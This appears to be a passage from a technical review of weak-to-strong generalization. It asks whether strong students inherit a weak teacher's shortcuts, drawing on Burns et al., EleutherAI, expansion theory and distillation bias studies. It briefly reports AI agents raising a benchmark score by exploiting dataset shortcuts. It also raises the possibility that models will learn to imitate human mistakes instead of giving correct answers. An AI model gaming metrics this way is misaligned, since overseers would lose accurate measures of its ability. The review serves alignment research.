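On the hopeful view, pretraining has already given a strong student a good representation of the core feature, so it can tell a duck from a sparrow, or work out who paid whom, before it sees any weak labels. The labels only need to indicate which of these abilities the task requires. If most of them fit the distinction between waterbirds and landbirds, a few wrong ones should do little harm.

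Burns and colleagues make this argument about work that people cannot fully check. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Supervision then has to bring out what the model already knows, which is easier than teaching it something new. They acknowledge that training also rewards the student for copying the teacher's mistakes.

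The research group EleutherAI describes the same tension in Bayesian terms. The weak teacher's labels are better evidence for its rules of thumb than for the truth, but pretraining gives the student a strong prior in favor of the truth. If that is right, the student's advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows, because enough evidence can overwhelm the prior.

### Students that beat their teachers

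Burns and colleagues tested the idea with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, covering subjects including ethics, common sense, inference and sentiment. They converted each dataset into questions with two possible answers, both about equally common. The teacher trained on half of each dataset's training data and labeled the other half.

Students did better than their teachers in almost every pairing. The median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks was above 20% even when a very weak teacher supervised a far larger student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with student size, as expected if larger models better represent what the tasks require.

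The trend did not hold on every task. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and fell as the students got larger. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The skills needed for the language tasks may also have been unusually easy to bring out, because the pretraining data probably contained similar questions with their answers. Burns and colleagues' image experiment partly addresses this objection, because its student had seen only unlabeled images in pretraining and still beat its teacher.

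Another of their experiments suggests that weak labels point a model toward the task. They trained linear probes on true labels to read the right answer from a model's final activations. On a subset of the language tasks, the probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to find in the student's activations, although the probes still needed true labels to find it.

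### Repeating the teacher's mistakes

The result that bears most directly on shortcuts comes from Burns and colleagues, who measured how often each student repeated its teacher's wrong answers. Larger students repeated fewer of them, even though training rewarded them for matching the teacher's labels and they had more capacity to do so. Early stopping cannot explain this, because it was not used in this comparison.

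A student that copied whatever it could would show the opposite trend, so this is good evidence for the view that strong students outgrow a weak teacher's shortcuts. But the students did copy some mistakes. Their agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer at least 10% of the time.

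Larger students also repeat fewer of the teacher's mistakes partly because they are more able, not only because they copy less. When there are only two possible answers, any student that gets an input wrong where the teacher did has repeated the teacher's mistake. Students trained on true labels would get some of these inputs wrong too, because they tend to be hard, and larger students would get fewer wrong. Separating the two effects would require the clean-label baseline's error rate on the same inputs.

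These mistakes also weren't selected for following a shortcut. Burns and colleagues' students gained least from labels whose errors were easy to imitate, so students might outgrow ordinary mistakes more readily than a simple rule such as "trees mean landbird".

### Rewarding the student's own confidence

Burns and colleagues also tried to help the student disagree with its teacher. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the student gives to one of the two answers, and $f_w(x)$ the teacher's probability for the same answer. Let $\hat f_t(x)$ be 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. Their confidence loss is

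$$L_{\mathrm{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The first term rewards agreement with the teacher, and the second rewards the student for being surer of its own current answer. They set $t$ so that half of each batch of examples is above it, which assumes that the two answers are equally common. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

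The loss is equivalent to training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the teacher gives a duck on a lawn a 0.3 probability of being a waterbird, and the student gives it 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's prediction becomes 1, and with $\alpha$ at 0.75 the blended label is 0.825, so training favors the student's answer over the teacher's. But if the student also relies on the lawn and gives the duck only 0.2, its prediction becomes 0 and the blended label is 0.075, which is further from the truth than the teacher's 0.3.

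With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by reducing the student's agreement with the teacher's mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the truth more often than its teacher's answers. The method slightly hurt smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or lowered accuracy.

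Rewarding confidence can also remove a shortcut, depending on the data. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied a related method that uses no teacher labels after the initial training. They started with a classifier trained on data in which a cue predicted the label, then trained it to be confident on unlabeled data in which the cue was unrelated to the label. They proved that, under certain conditions, this shrinks a linear classifier's weight on the cue to zero.

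The proof depends on how the cue affects the classifier's score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. In the new data, the cue adds only random noise to that score. The loss is roughly $e^{-|\text{score}|}$. If the core feature gives an example a score far from zero, the noise raises the average loss, and training reduces the weight on the cue. If the core feature leaves the score near zero, noise in either direction makes the classifier more confident, and training increases the weight. The first effect is stronger when the starting classifier is fairly accurate, does not rely too much on the cue, and classifies enough examples with moderate confidence. If the classifier ignores the core feature entirely, training only increases its reliance on the cue.

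These conditions are hard for a weak-to-strong student to meet. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, whereas the theorem requires no relationship between the two. A transfer set with more varied backgrounds would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, but the student would still be learning from the teacher's labels.

### Why a wrong label can be hard to fit

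Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct its teacher without assuming that the teacher's errors are random. They treat the teacher as a fixed rule that always gives the same input the same label, right or wrong. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Define which inputs count as neighbors. They might be inputs that are close together in the student's representation, or sentences that paraphrase each other.
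2. Suppose the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. Lang and colleagues call this robustness.
3. Take an input that the teacher labeled wrongly but whose neighbors of the same class mostly have the right label.
4. If the student copies the wrong label, it will tend to give the same wrong answer to the neighbors, and so disagree with their labels.
5. Copying the mistake therefore costs more training error than it saves, and the student does better to get the input right.

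The argument works only if enough wrongly labeled inputs have rightly labeled neighbors. Lang and colleagues measure this with an expansion constant $c$. Take any large enough set of rightly labeled inputs that some possible student would classify correctly and robustly. The neighbors of that set must include a share of the wrongly labeled inputs at least $c$ times as large as the set's own share of the rightly labeled ones. Within one class, if the teacher's error rate is $\alpha$ (below one half) and the student fits the labels well enough, then

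$$\mathrm{err}(f, y) \le \mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y) + \alpha\Big(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\Big) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\Pr(f \text{ not robust}).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}(f, y)$ is the student's true error and $\mathrm{err}(f, \tilde y)$ is its disagreement with the weak labels. When $c$ is zero, the first two terms limit the student's error to its disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's own error. A larger $c$ lowers this limit, possibly below the teacher's error rate.

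Their experiment doubles as a small test of whether a student outgrows a shortcut. The teacher was a rule that called a film review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. A positive review that mentions a horrible villain is a counterexample to this rule. The student was a linear classifier on top of sentence representations from a pretrained model. The last column gives its worst result in five runs, on reviews that the rule had labeled:

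| Reviews | Expansion | Teacher's error | Predicted limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but did no better than the rule on positive ones, and the theory correctly predicted which class would improve. The student's representation was essential, because a student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule exactly, with nothing to push it toward the correct labels. But this is one dataset with one very crude teacher, and without a clean-label baseline it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from the rule.

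### When the neighbors are wrong too

Whether the student can correct the teacher's mistake on a duck on a lawn depends on which photographs are near it in the student's representation. If the representation groups pictures by bird, the neighbors are mostly ducks on lakes, which the teacher labels correctly, and the student can correct the mistake. If it groups them by background, the neighbors from the same class are other waterbirds on land. A teacher that relies entirely on the background mislabels all of those, so $c$ is close to zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect a correction. Nearby landbirds make a correction even less likely, because the teacher correctly labels them "landbird". If the teacher mislabels only 40% of waterbirds on land, the student has more correctly labeled neighbors to learn from.

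The theorem allows any definition of neighbors, so one could count images of the same bird on two backgrounds as neighbors. Expansion would then be high, but the student would also have to be robust, which here means giving the same answer on both backgrounds. A student that does this is already ignoring the shortcut. The theory therefore shows that a student with little tendency to use the background can resist labels that depend on it, but it does not show by itself that a strong student will outgrow its teacher's shortcut.

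Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, offer a more hopeful account. They divide the evidence in an input into an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Many inputs contain both. The teacher labels these correctly from the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those labels. In Waterbirds, for example, a teacher that uses only the background still labels thousands of pictures correctly, and a student can learn about the birds from them.

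Shin and colleagues tested this on 19 language datasets, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student generally gained more when a larger share of its training inputs contained both patterns, as estimated by an algorithm they designed. In a simulation where they controlled the patterns directly, the student improved most on inputs with only the hard pattern, where the teacher could only guess.

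However, those simulated inputs lacked the easy pattern, like a photo of a duck against a blank wall. In a counterexample, such as a duck on a lawn, the easy pattern is present and points to the wrong answer. Shin and colleagues do not explain which pattern a student that has learned both will follow in that case. Their algorithm also finds inputs with only the hard pattern by looking for low teacher confidence. A teacher misled by a background may be quite confident, so the algorithm could easily miss counterexamples.

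### Errors that average out

Several theoretical papers since 2025 prove that students can beat their teachers in simplified models. One result in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) comes close to formalizing the idea that strong students outgrow a weak teacher's shortcuts. A pretrained student learns the easy, task-specific part of a problem from its teacher and keeps the hard part from pretraining, even though the teacher never learned it.

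Other gains come from removing noise. In linear regression with a standard penalty on large weights, Moniri and Hassani show that a student can outperform a teacher whose penalty was too weak by correcting for it. If the teacher's penalty was at or above its best value, a student trained the same way cannot outperform it. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that a student can beat a teacher of exactly the same kind in linear regression, but only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because too few carry too little signal and too many let the student learn the teacher's noise. The improvement can be large. In the random networks studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's.

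A shortcut is not this kind of noise, because retraining the teacher on a fresh sample with the same link between birds and backgrounds would change its random errors but not its reliance on backgrounds. Wu and colleagues make a related distinction in regression, where the student can filter out the teacher's variance but is still limited by what the teacher is structurally unable to learn. In an example by Li and Cai, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, yet the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the largest component of the teachers' error. Proofs that students remove noise therefore give little reason to expect them to remove a shortcut they can represent.

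### Open models and newer methods

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) as the teacher and Llama 3 (8 billion) as the student. Every model was nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, which left nothing to recover. PGR was positive on the other 21, so the basic result does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of those 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is compatible with Burns and colleagues' results, where the large benefits appeared with much bigger gaps between teacher and student.

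Students also gain more from teachers that are unlike them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 12 pairs of open models on 15 datasets. They measured how much two models' answers agreed beyond what their accuracies would produce, and found larger gains on tasks where this agreement was lower. They attribute this to the two models having learned different things. If so, a shortcut that the student already shares with its teacher should be harder to outgrow. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make shared shortcuts more common.

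The most impressive recent results come from choosing which weak labels to use. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its answers was right, using true labels from a different dataset. They then kept only the labels that the network trusted most. These are average accuracies on five sets of multiple-choice questions, in percent:

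| Student | Teacher | Student before training | All weak labels* | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 13 billion parameters | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

*A random sample of them, equal in number to the trusted labels.

Trusted labels were about as useful as true ones, which fits the idea that labels only need to indicate what the task is. The table also shows a weakness of PGR. The OLMo2 student has a PGR of 83% with unfiltered labels, but it would have had 81% with no training, because it was already far better than its teacher. A high PGR can therefore reflect the student's prior ability and be a poor measure of how it responded to wrong labels.

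Filtering has an uncertain effect on shortcut reliance. If the network removes mislabeled counterexamples, the student no longer learns from those errors. But the student may then see almost no counterexamples, and both the shortcut and the core feature would fit the remaining labels.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Almost all the experimental evidence that strong students outgrow a weak teacher's shortcuts consists of average scores on ordinary test sets, which can be high even when a student fails on counterexamples. If strict word-overlap counterexamples were as rare in a test set as they are in MNLI's training data, a student could get every one of them wrong and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

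Burns and colleagues' 22 datasets include PAWS and one round of ANLI, but they hid the datasets' names in their plots, so readers cannot pick out those results. Even a good score on PAWS would not show that the student had outgrown its teacher's shortcut, because the teacher was trained on PAWS itself, where word overlap is a poor guide to the label. A better test would use a teacher that had learned the overlap shortcut from QQP.

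Testing on less familiar data does not always help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, compared with 0.23 for the best existing method that the researchers had tuned by hand. One of the agents' best methods brought no significant improvement on a much larger commercial model.

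On other tasks, the agents raised PGR by finding shortcuts of their own. In a task about checking mathematical solutions, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In a similar task with code, they grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others. Methods that exploited these patterns also scored well on the separate test sets of competition mathematics and harder programming problems, because the same patterns held there.

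## The case that strong students inherit a weak teacher's shortcuts

A teacher that follows a shortcut makes systematic mistakes. If it labels every bird in a forest a landbird, it will mislabel every waterbird there, and a student can learn that rule from a handful of examples. Random mistakes follow no rule, so a student can reproduce them only by memorizing each one. On the pessimistic view, shortcut errors are therefore among the easiest to inherit. The student's own knowledge of birds does not protect it, because training rewards it only for matching the teacher's labels.

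If this view is right, students should improve least on their teachers when the teachers' errors are easy to copy, and long training on weak labels should eventually make students less accurate.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its teacher perfectly, with a PGR of zero. The student can therefore outperform its teacher only if it imitates the teacher imperfectly.

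On the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training when teacher and student were close in size. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen every example once. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen repeatedly, cannot explain a decline that early. More likely, the students were learning general patterns in the teacher's errors.

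To estimate how much performance was lost, Burns and colleagues used true labels to choose when to stop training, which a developer with only weak labels could not do. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot task. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. With the confidence loss, the stopping point mattered much less.

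This is good evidence that students learn some of their teachers' errors as training goes on, but it doesn't show that those errors are shortcuts. It is also compatible with the finding that larger students agree less with their teachers' mistakes, because a larger student can start out with much better answers and still get worse as it learns to match the labels.

### Making the errors easier to copy

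Burns and colleagues also ran experiments that controlled how easily a student could imitate the teacher. In one, they passed science questions through a mid-sized language model, saved its internal features, and trained linear classifiers that could use only the first $k$ features. A classifier with more features can exactly reproduce one with fewer by giving the extra features zero weight, so every student could imitate its teacher perfectly. The teachers trained on 10,000 questions and labeled another 13,000 for the students.

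Students barely improved on these labels but improved greatly on equally inaccurate labels with random errors. They also agreed with their teachers far more often than the teachers were right.

A third version mixed random and systematic errors. The experimenters took the labels of a classifier with 300 features, flipped some at random, and used them to train a student that could use every feature. The student came close to the 300-feature classifier's accuracy. It had removed the random errors but gained little beyond that, even though it had more information about each question than the classifier did. A student can therefore be much more accurate than its training labels and still have most of the teacher's systematic errors.

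These teachers made mistakes because they lacked information, which is not quite the same as following a shortcut. The students were also unusual because they shared all of their teachers' features. They still did not copy their teachers perfectly, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

In another experiment, they made six sets of weak labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak teacher. For the others, they started from the true labels and flipped those of:

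- random inputs
- the longest inputs
- the shortest inputs
- the inputs on which the clean-label baseline was least confident
- the inputs that the baseline got right with the most confidence

PGR varied widely among the six sets. The errors on long inputs most resemble shortcut errors, since the input's length shows where the labels are wrong. Students learned to reproduce these errors much faster than a real teacher's. With random errors, their accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The comparison may understate how easily a student learns a real shortcut, because reproducing an error on a long input requires working out the right answer and then reversing it, while copying a background shortcut only requires looking at the background.

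The most extreme experiment added a sentence to every prompt that stated the teacher's answer and asked for the student's own. Copying then required no knowledge of the task. These are the average PGRs:

| Training method | Original tasks | Teacher's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The students' pretraining was the same in both columns, so good representations of a task are not enough for a student to outperform its teacher. The confidence loss still produced real gains on several tasks, but the average gain was small and varied a lot. These results are the best experimental support for the pessimistic view, although students are less likely to learn real shortcuts. The added sentence predicted every weak label, while a background predicts only some of them.

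Burns and colleagues think their main results may be too optimistic because their students had no particular practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes. Future models that learn from human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the right one.

### Which errors a student keeps

Inheritance follows an exact rule in a simple theoretical case. Let $f$ be the true function, and let the teacher predict $g = f + e$, where $e$ is its error. The student has fixed features from pretraining and trains only a final linear layer on them, using squared error and unlimited data. The functions it can express form a linear space $S$. Let $P$ be the projection onto $S$, which gives the part of a function that the student can represent, and let $Q$ give the remainder. Let $\|h\|^2$ be the average of $h(x)^2$ over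 all inputs.

1. Training on the weak labels finds the function in $S$ closest to $g$, which is $Pg = Pf + Pe$.
2. Training on true labels would give $Pf$, with error $A = \|Qf\|^2$. This is the clean-label baseline and the student's own floor.
3. The difference between the weakly trained student and the truth is $Pg - f = Pe - Qf$.
4. $Pe$ lies in $S$ and $Qf$ is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add:

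$$\text{student error} = A + \|Pe\|^2.$$

The teacher's own error splits in the same way, into $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{weak-to-strong gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - A.$$

Li and Cai derive the rule that the student keeps every part of the teacher's error that it can represent and loses the rest. The term $\|Pe\|^2$ is also the student's extra error over the clean-label baseline, so it measures how much error the student has inherited.

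Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had proved a related result for any student whose possible functions form a convex set (one that contains every weighted average of its members). If the set includes the true function, then

$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The proof is geometric. The student is the point in the set closest to the teacher. Seen from that point, the teacher and the truth are at least 90 degrees apart, so the squared distance between them is at least the sum of their squared distances from the student. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit. In this setting, a student improves on its teacher by failing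 to fit the teacher's labels, and it has no trouble fitting a shortcut that it can represent.

For example, suppose a teacher has a squared error of 1 along the background cue and 4 in directions the student cannot represent, for a total of 5. The student can represent the true function, so $A = 0$. Its error is 1, for a gain of 4 and a PGR of 80%, but it has kept the whole shortcut.

The effect on counterexamples can be severe. Let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $a$ be 1 for water and −1 for land. The teacher predicts $y + a + u$, where $u$ is the error that the student cannot represent, so the student learns $y + a$. Its output is 2 or −2, with the right sign, when bird and background agree, but 0 when they disagree, which favors neither class. If the teacher gave the background a weight just above 1, the student would get every counterexample wrong and everything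 else right, and its PGR would still be about 80%.

More generally, Li and Cai show that for a given teacher error and floor, the student's error can be anywhere from $A$ to $A$ plus the teacher's error. A few true labels can still help choose between teachers.

The rule implies that a student able to represent more will inherit more of its teacher's errors, and that one able to represent everything will copy its teacher exactly. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer errors. The results probably differ because the rule assumes unlimited data and complete training, while their students trained briefly on limited data. Li and Cai also analyze students that stop training early or have a penalty on large weights. These students keep only part of an error, and an error can even help them. For example, if a teacher doubles the true values, a student that halves every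 value it learns will be exactly right.

The rule also assumes fixed features, but full fine-tuning changes them. It measures squared error, even though a classifier only has to choose the right label. In the example, a student that gave the background half the weight it gave the bird would still classify every counterexample correctly. Partial inheritance may therefore cause no errors unless the core feature is hard to see.

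### Teacher bias that more data does not remove

Recent theory supports the view that students inherit a teacher's systematic errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* studies a teacher that has a fixed bias and labels inputs from a different population than its training data. Both models use kernel regression, which makes predictions from an input's similarity to training examples, and the teacher smooths its predictions too heavily. If a student matches this teacher's outputs, its error stays above a fixed constant, no matter how much labeled data the teacher has or how carefully a developer tunes the student.

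The same paper illustrates the problem by training neural networks to fit a curve. In one case, the teacher has 10 hidden units and the student has 128, which makes this a small-scale version of weak-to-strong training. The student could fit the true curve much better than its teacher, but when trained on the teacher's outputs, it tends to reproduce the teacher's distortions.

The paper's remedy is to have the teacher predict the student's errors instead of the right answers:

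1. Compare the student's predictions with true labels on the teacher's training data.
2. Train the teacher to predict the differences.
3. Have the teacher estimate the differences on the transfer set, and adjust the student to reduce them.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the teacher's estimates are always half the correct value. If the correct value is 1, a student that copies the teacher stays at 0.5. With the new method, a student that starts at 0 has an error of 1, which the teacher estimates as 0.5, so the student moves to 0.5. The remaining error is 0.5, which the teacher estimates as 0.25, so the student moves to 0.75, then 0.875 and so on. The teacher is as biased as before, but the error it estimates shrinks with each step. In the kernel setting, this method achieves the best error rate that any method can guarantee.

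When applied to shortcuts, the method works only if the teacher can detect the core feature. The teacher's estimates in the example are too low, but they still change with the true value. A teacher that can detect only backgrounds cannot predict errors that depend on the bird, so it cannot help correct them.

In the linear models that Wu and colleagues study, the student's error has three sources: a mismatch between its features and the teacher's, noise passed on from the teacher's training, and the student's own training. The student can filter out the noise but is still limited by what the teacher is structurally unable to learn. Burns and colleagues saw the same result when they added random errors to the labels of the 300-feature classifier.

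### Evidence from distillation

In knowledge distillation, a large teacher usually trains a smaller student, the opposite of a weak teacher training a strong one. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and often the true labels as well. Researchers have studied in some detail what students learn from their teachers.

Students can acquire habits that are absent from their own training examples. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained an image model, the teacher, on photographs with randomly altered colors. The teacher gave the same answer to a photograph and a recolored copy 92.5% of the time. A smaller student trained without altered colors did so 71.3% of the time, but 82.1% when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The improvement was much smaller when the teacher had no training with altered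 colors. Students also picked up weaknesses. Images designed to fool one teacher fooled a student trained without that teacher 44.2% of the time, and students trained with it 48% to 52% of the time.

Ojha and colleagues explain this by noting that a probability shows how far an input is from the teacher's decision boundary, while a label shows only which side it is on. If the teacher is a linear model with $m$ features, its exact scores on $m+1$ suitable examples determine all of its weights. A shortcut could therefore pass to a student through small differences in confidence on correctly labeled pictures, even if the transfer set contains no mislabeled counterexamples. Burns and colleagues trained their students on such probabilities in their language tasks.

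Ordinary tests can miss this copying. Ojha and colleagues found that distillation barely changed how often student and teacher agreed on normal photographs. On pictures reduced to their edges, however, agreement for one pair of models rose from 12% to at least 30% with some distillation methods. A student might similarly show little sign of its teacher's shortcut until it receives unusual inputs.

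They also tested whether a fair student becomes unfair by learning from an unfair teacher. Both models were the same size and classified faces by sex. Because of their training photographs, the student was about equally accurate for seven racial groups, while the teacher was less accurate for one of them. Learning from the teacher raised the student's accuracy on average, but less for that group, so the student inherited a disparity even though its accuracy on the group did not fall.

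Accuracy on some groups does fall in other experiments. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, compared distilled students with the same models trained only on true labels, which is the comparison that inheritance requires. The table shows how distillation changed accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points. The numbers in the model names are their depths:

| Teacher | Student | All classes | Ten worst classes |
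|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

The same thing happened when the task was to predict people's incomes from census data. Distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

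Lukasik and colleagues trace the harm to confident mistakes by the teacher. On a dataset with many rare classes, they looked at the half of the classes where the teacher was least accurate. There, the teacher on average gave more probability to a wrong class than to the right one, and the student generally did even worse than the teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on the worst class in three other tests, one of which also had rare classes, so rarity alone was not enough to cause harm. A teacher that follows a shortcut may well be confident when it is wrong, so its errors on counterexamples could pass to the student in the same way. But most of the groups they studied were whole classes, and they did not test whether any particular cue had misled the teacher.

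Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, did use known shortcuts, but with teachers that largely avoided them. They trained large teachers with group DRO and had smaller students learn from them on data in which the shortcut still predicted the label. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity, and the shortcut in MNLI is negation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

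| Dataset | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and true labels equally | Student, true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8 | 84.9 | 67.9 | 33.8 |
| CelebA | 90.7 | 84.4 | 62.0 | 44.1 |
| CivilComments | 78.9 | 74.0 | 69.1 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | 78.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 14.1 |

Students had the highest worst-group accuracy when they learned only from the teacher's outputs. They picked up much of the teacher's resistance to the shortcut from those outputs, which makes it more plausible that students could pick up a different teacher's reliance on a shortcut in the same way.

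However, the table also shows students using shortcuts that their teachers mostly did not, since true labels on skewed data were enough to produce very low worst-group accuracy. The MNLI result is harder to interpret, because the student that learned only from outputs averaged 57.3% across all examples, compared with 80.3% for its teacher. Much of its low worst-group accuracy probably comes from being weak at the task overall. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) addresses the same problem, which is that distillation only partly transfers a large model's lower dependence on spurious correlations.

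### From smaller students to stronger ones

A small student may adopt a shortcut because it cannot learn the core feature well, a problem that a strong student is less likely to have. But some of the harm in these experiments occurred when student and teacher were the same size, so a student need not be weaker than its teacher to inherit shortcuts. Among the same-size pairs in Lukasik and colleagues' ImageNet results, the accuracy lost on the worst classes shrank from 3.80 points for the smallest models to 0.43 for the largest. Strong students would suffer little if that trend continued, but the teachers grew along with the students, so the improvement may have come from better labels.

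Students seem to copy a teacher more easily when the two have similar architectures. Ojha and colleagues found that properties transferred less readily from transformers to convolutional networks, an older type of image model, than between two convolutional networks. Most weak-to-strong experiments on language use transformers for both models, which should make the student more likely to inherit the teacher's shortcuts.

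It is hard to predict whether students would inherit shortcuts more or less strongly in weak-to-strong training than in distillation, because the two methods train students differently. Distillation often includes true labels, which can correct some of the teacher's mistakes, whereas a weak-to-strong student has only the weak labels. But distillation also tends to involve many passes through the data, which gives a student more time to learn its teacher's shortcuts than a brief fine-tuning run does.

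## Direct tests of shortcut inheritance from weak teachers

A direct test of shortcut inheritance needs a weak teacher that relies on a known shortcut, a stronger student trained only on that teacher's labels, and a separate score on counterexamples to that shortcut. Liu and colleagues come closest to such a test. They varied the share of counterexamples in the teacher's training data and in the transfer set, derived formulas for the resulting errors, and ran experiments on four image datasets. Surprisingly, when the teacher's training data had few counterexamples, adding more to the transfer set usually made the student worse.

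### A regression with two groups

In the theory, both models predict a number, and each example belongs to a majority or a minority group. Liu and colleagues illustrate the groups with cows and camels. A cow in a pasture belongs to the majority because its background is typical, while a cow in a desert belongs to the minority. The label is a weighted sum of $d_z$ core features plus random noise, with the same weights in both groups, so a model that uses only the core features makes the best possible predictions for both.

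Both models also have group features, whose averages differ between the two groups. Each model multiplies these by the core features, and the product can represent the background. Suppose the label is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and typicality is 1 for a typical background and −1 for an untypical one. Their product is then 1 for every pasture and −1 for every desert. The weak teacher needs more group features than the strong student to describe what is typical. The teacher has $p_T$ group dimensions, including a constant, so it must estimate $p_T$ coefficients for every core feature.

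Training follows the usual weak-to-strong steps, and both models fit their labels by least squares. The minority share is $\eta_\ell$ among the teacher's $n$ labeled examples, $\eta_u$ in the transfer set and $\eta_t$ in the test set. The value of $\eta_t$ is 0.5 for a balanced test and 1 for a test on the minority alone.

Let $\mu_T$ be the difference between the two groups' averages in the teacher's group features, $\mu_S$ the same difference for the student, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ the variance within a group. The matrix $\Xi$ measures how far the two models' group features overlap, and is zero if they have nothing in common. In units of $\sigma_y^2 d_z/n$, where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the label noise, the expected errors are

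$$\text{teacher error} = p_T + \frac{\|(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2},$$

$$\text{student error} = 1 + \|\Xi\|_F^2 + \frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}.$$

The second formula omits a term that vanishes as the transfer set grows. In both formulas, the part before the fraction comes from label noise and would exist even without groups. The fraction is the extra error caused by mismatched minority shares.

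For example, suppose the teacher has three group dimensions, the student's group features have nothing in common with the teacher's, and the group separation $\|\mu_T\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$ is 10, which puts the group averages about 3.2 standard deviations apart. If 5% of the teacher's training examples are from the minority and the test is balanced, the teacher's error is $3 + 0.45^2 \times 10 = 5.025$. The student's error is 1 if its transfer set also has 5% minority examples, and $1 + 0.45^2 \times 10 = 3.025$ if its transfer set is balanced.

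The student beats its teacher both times, but balancing the transfer set triples its error, even though the test is balanced too.

### Why balancing can hurt

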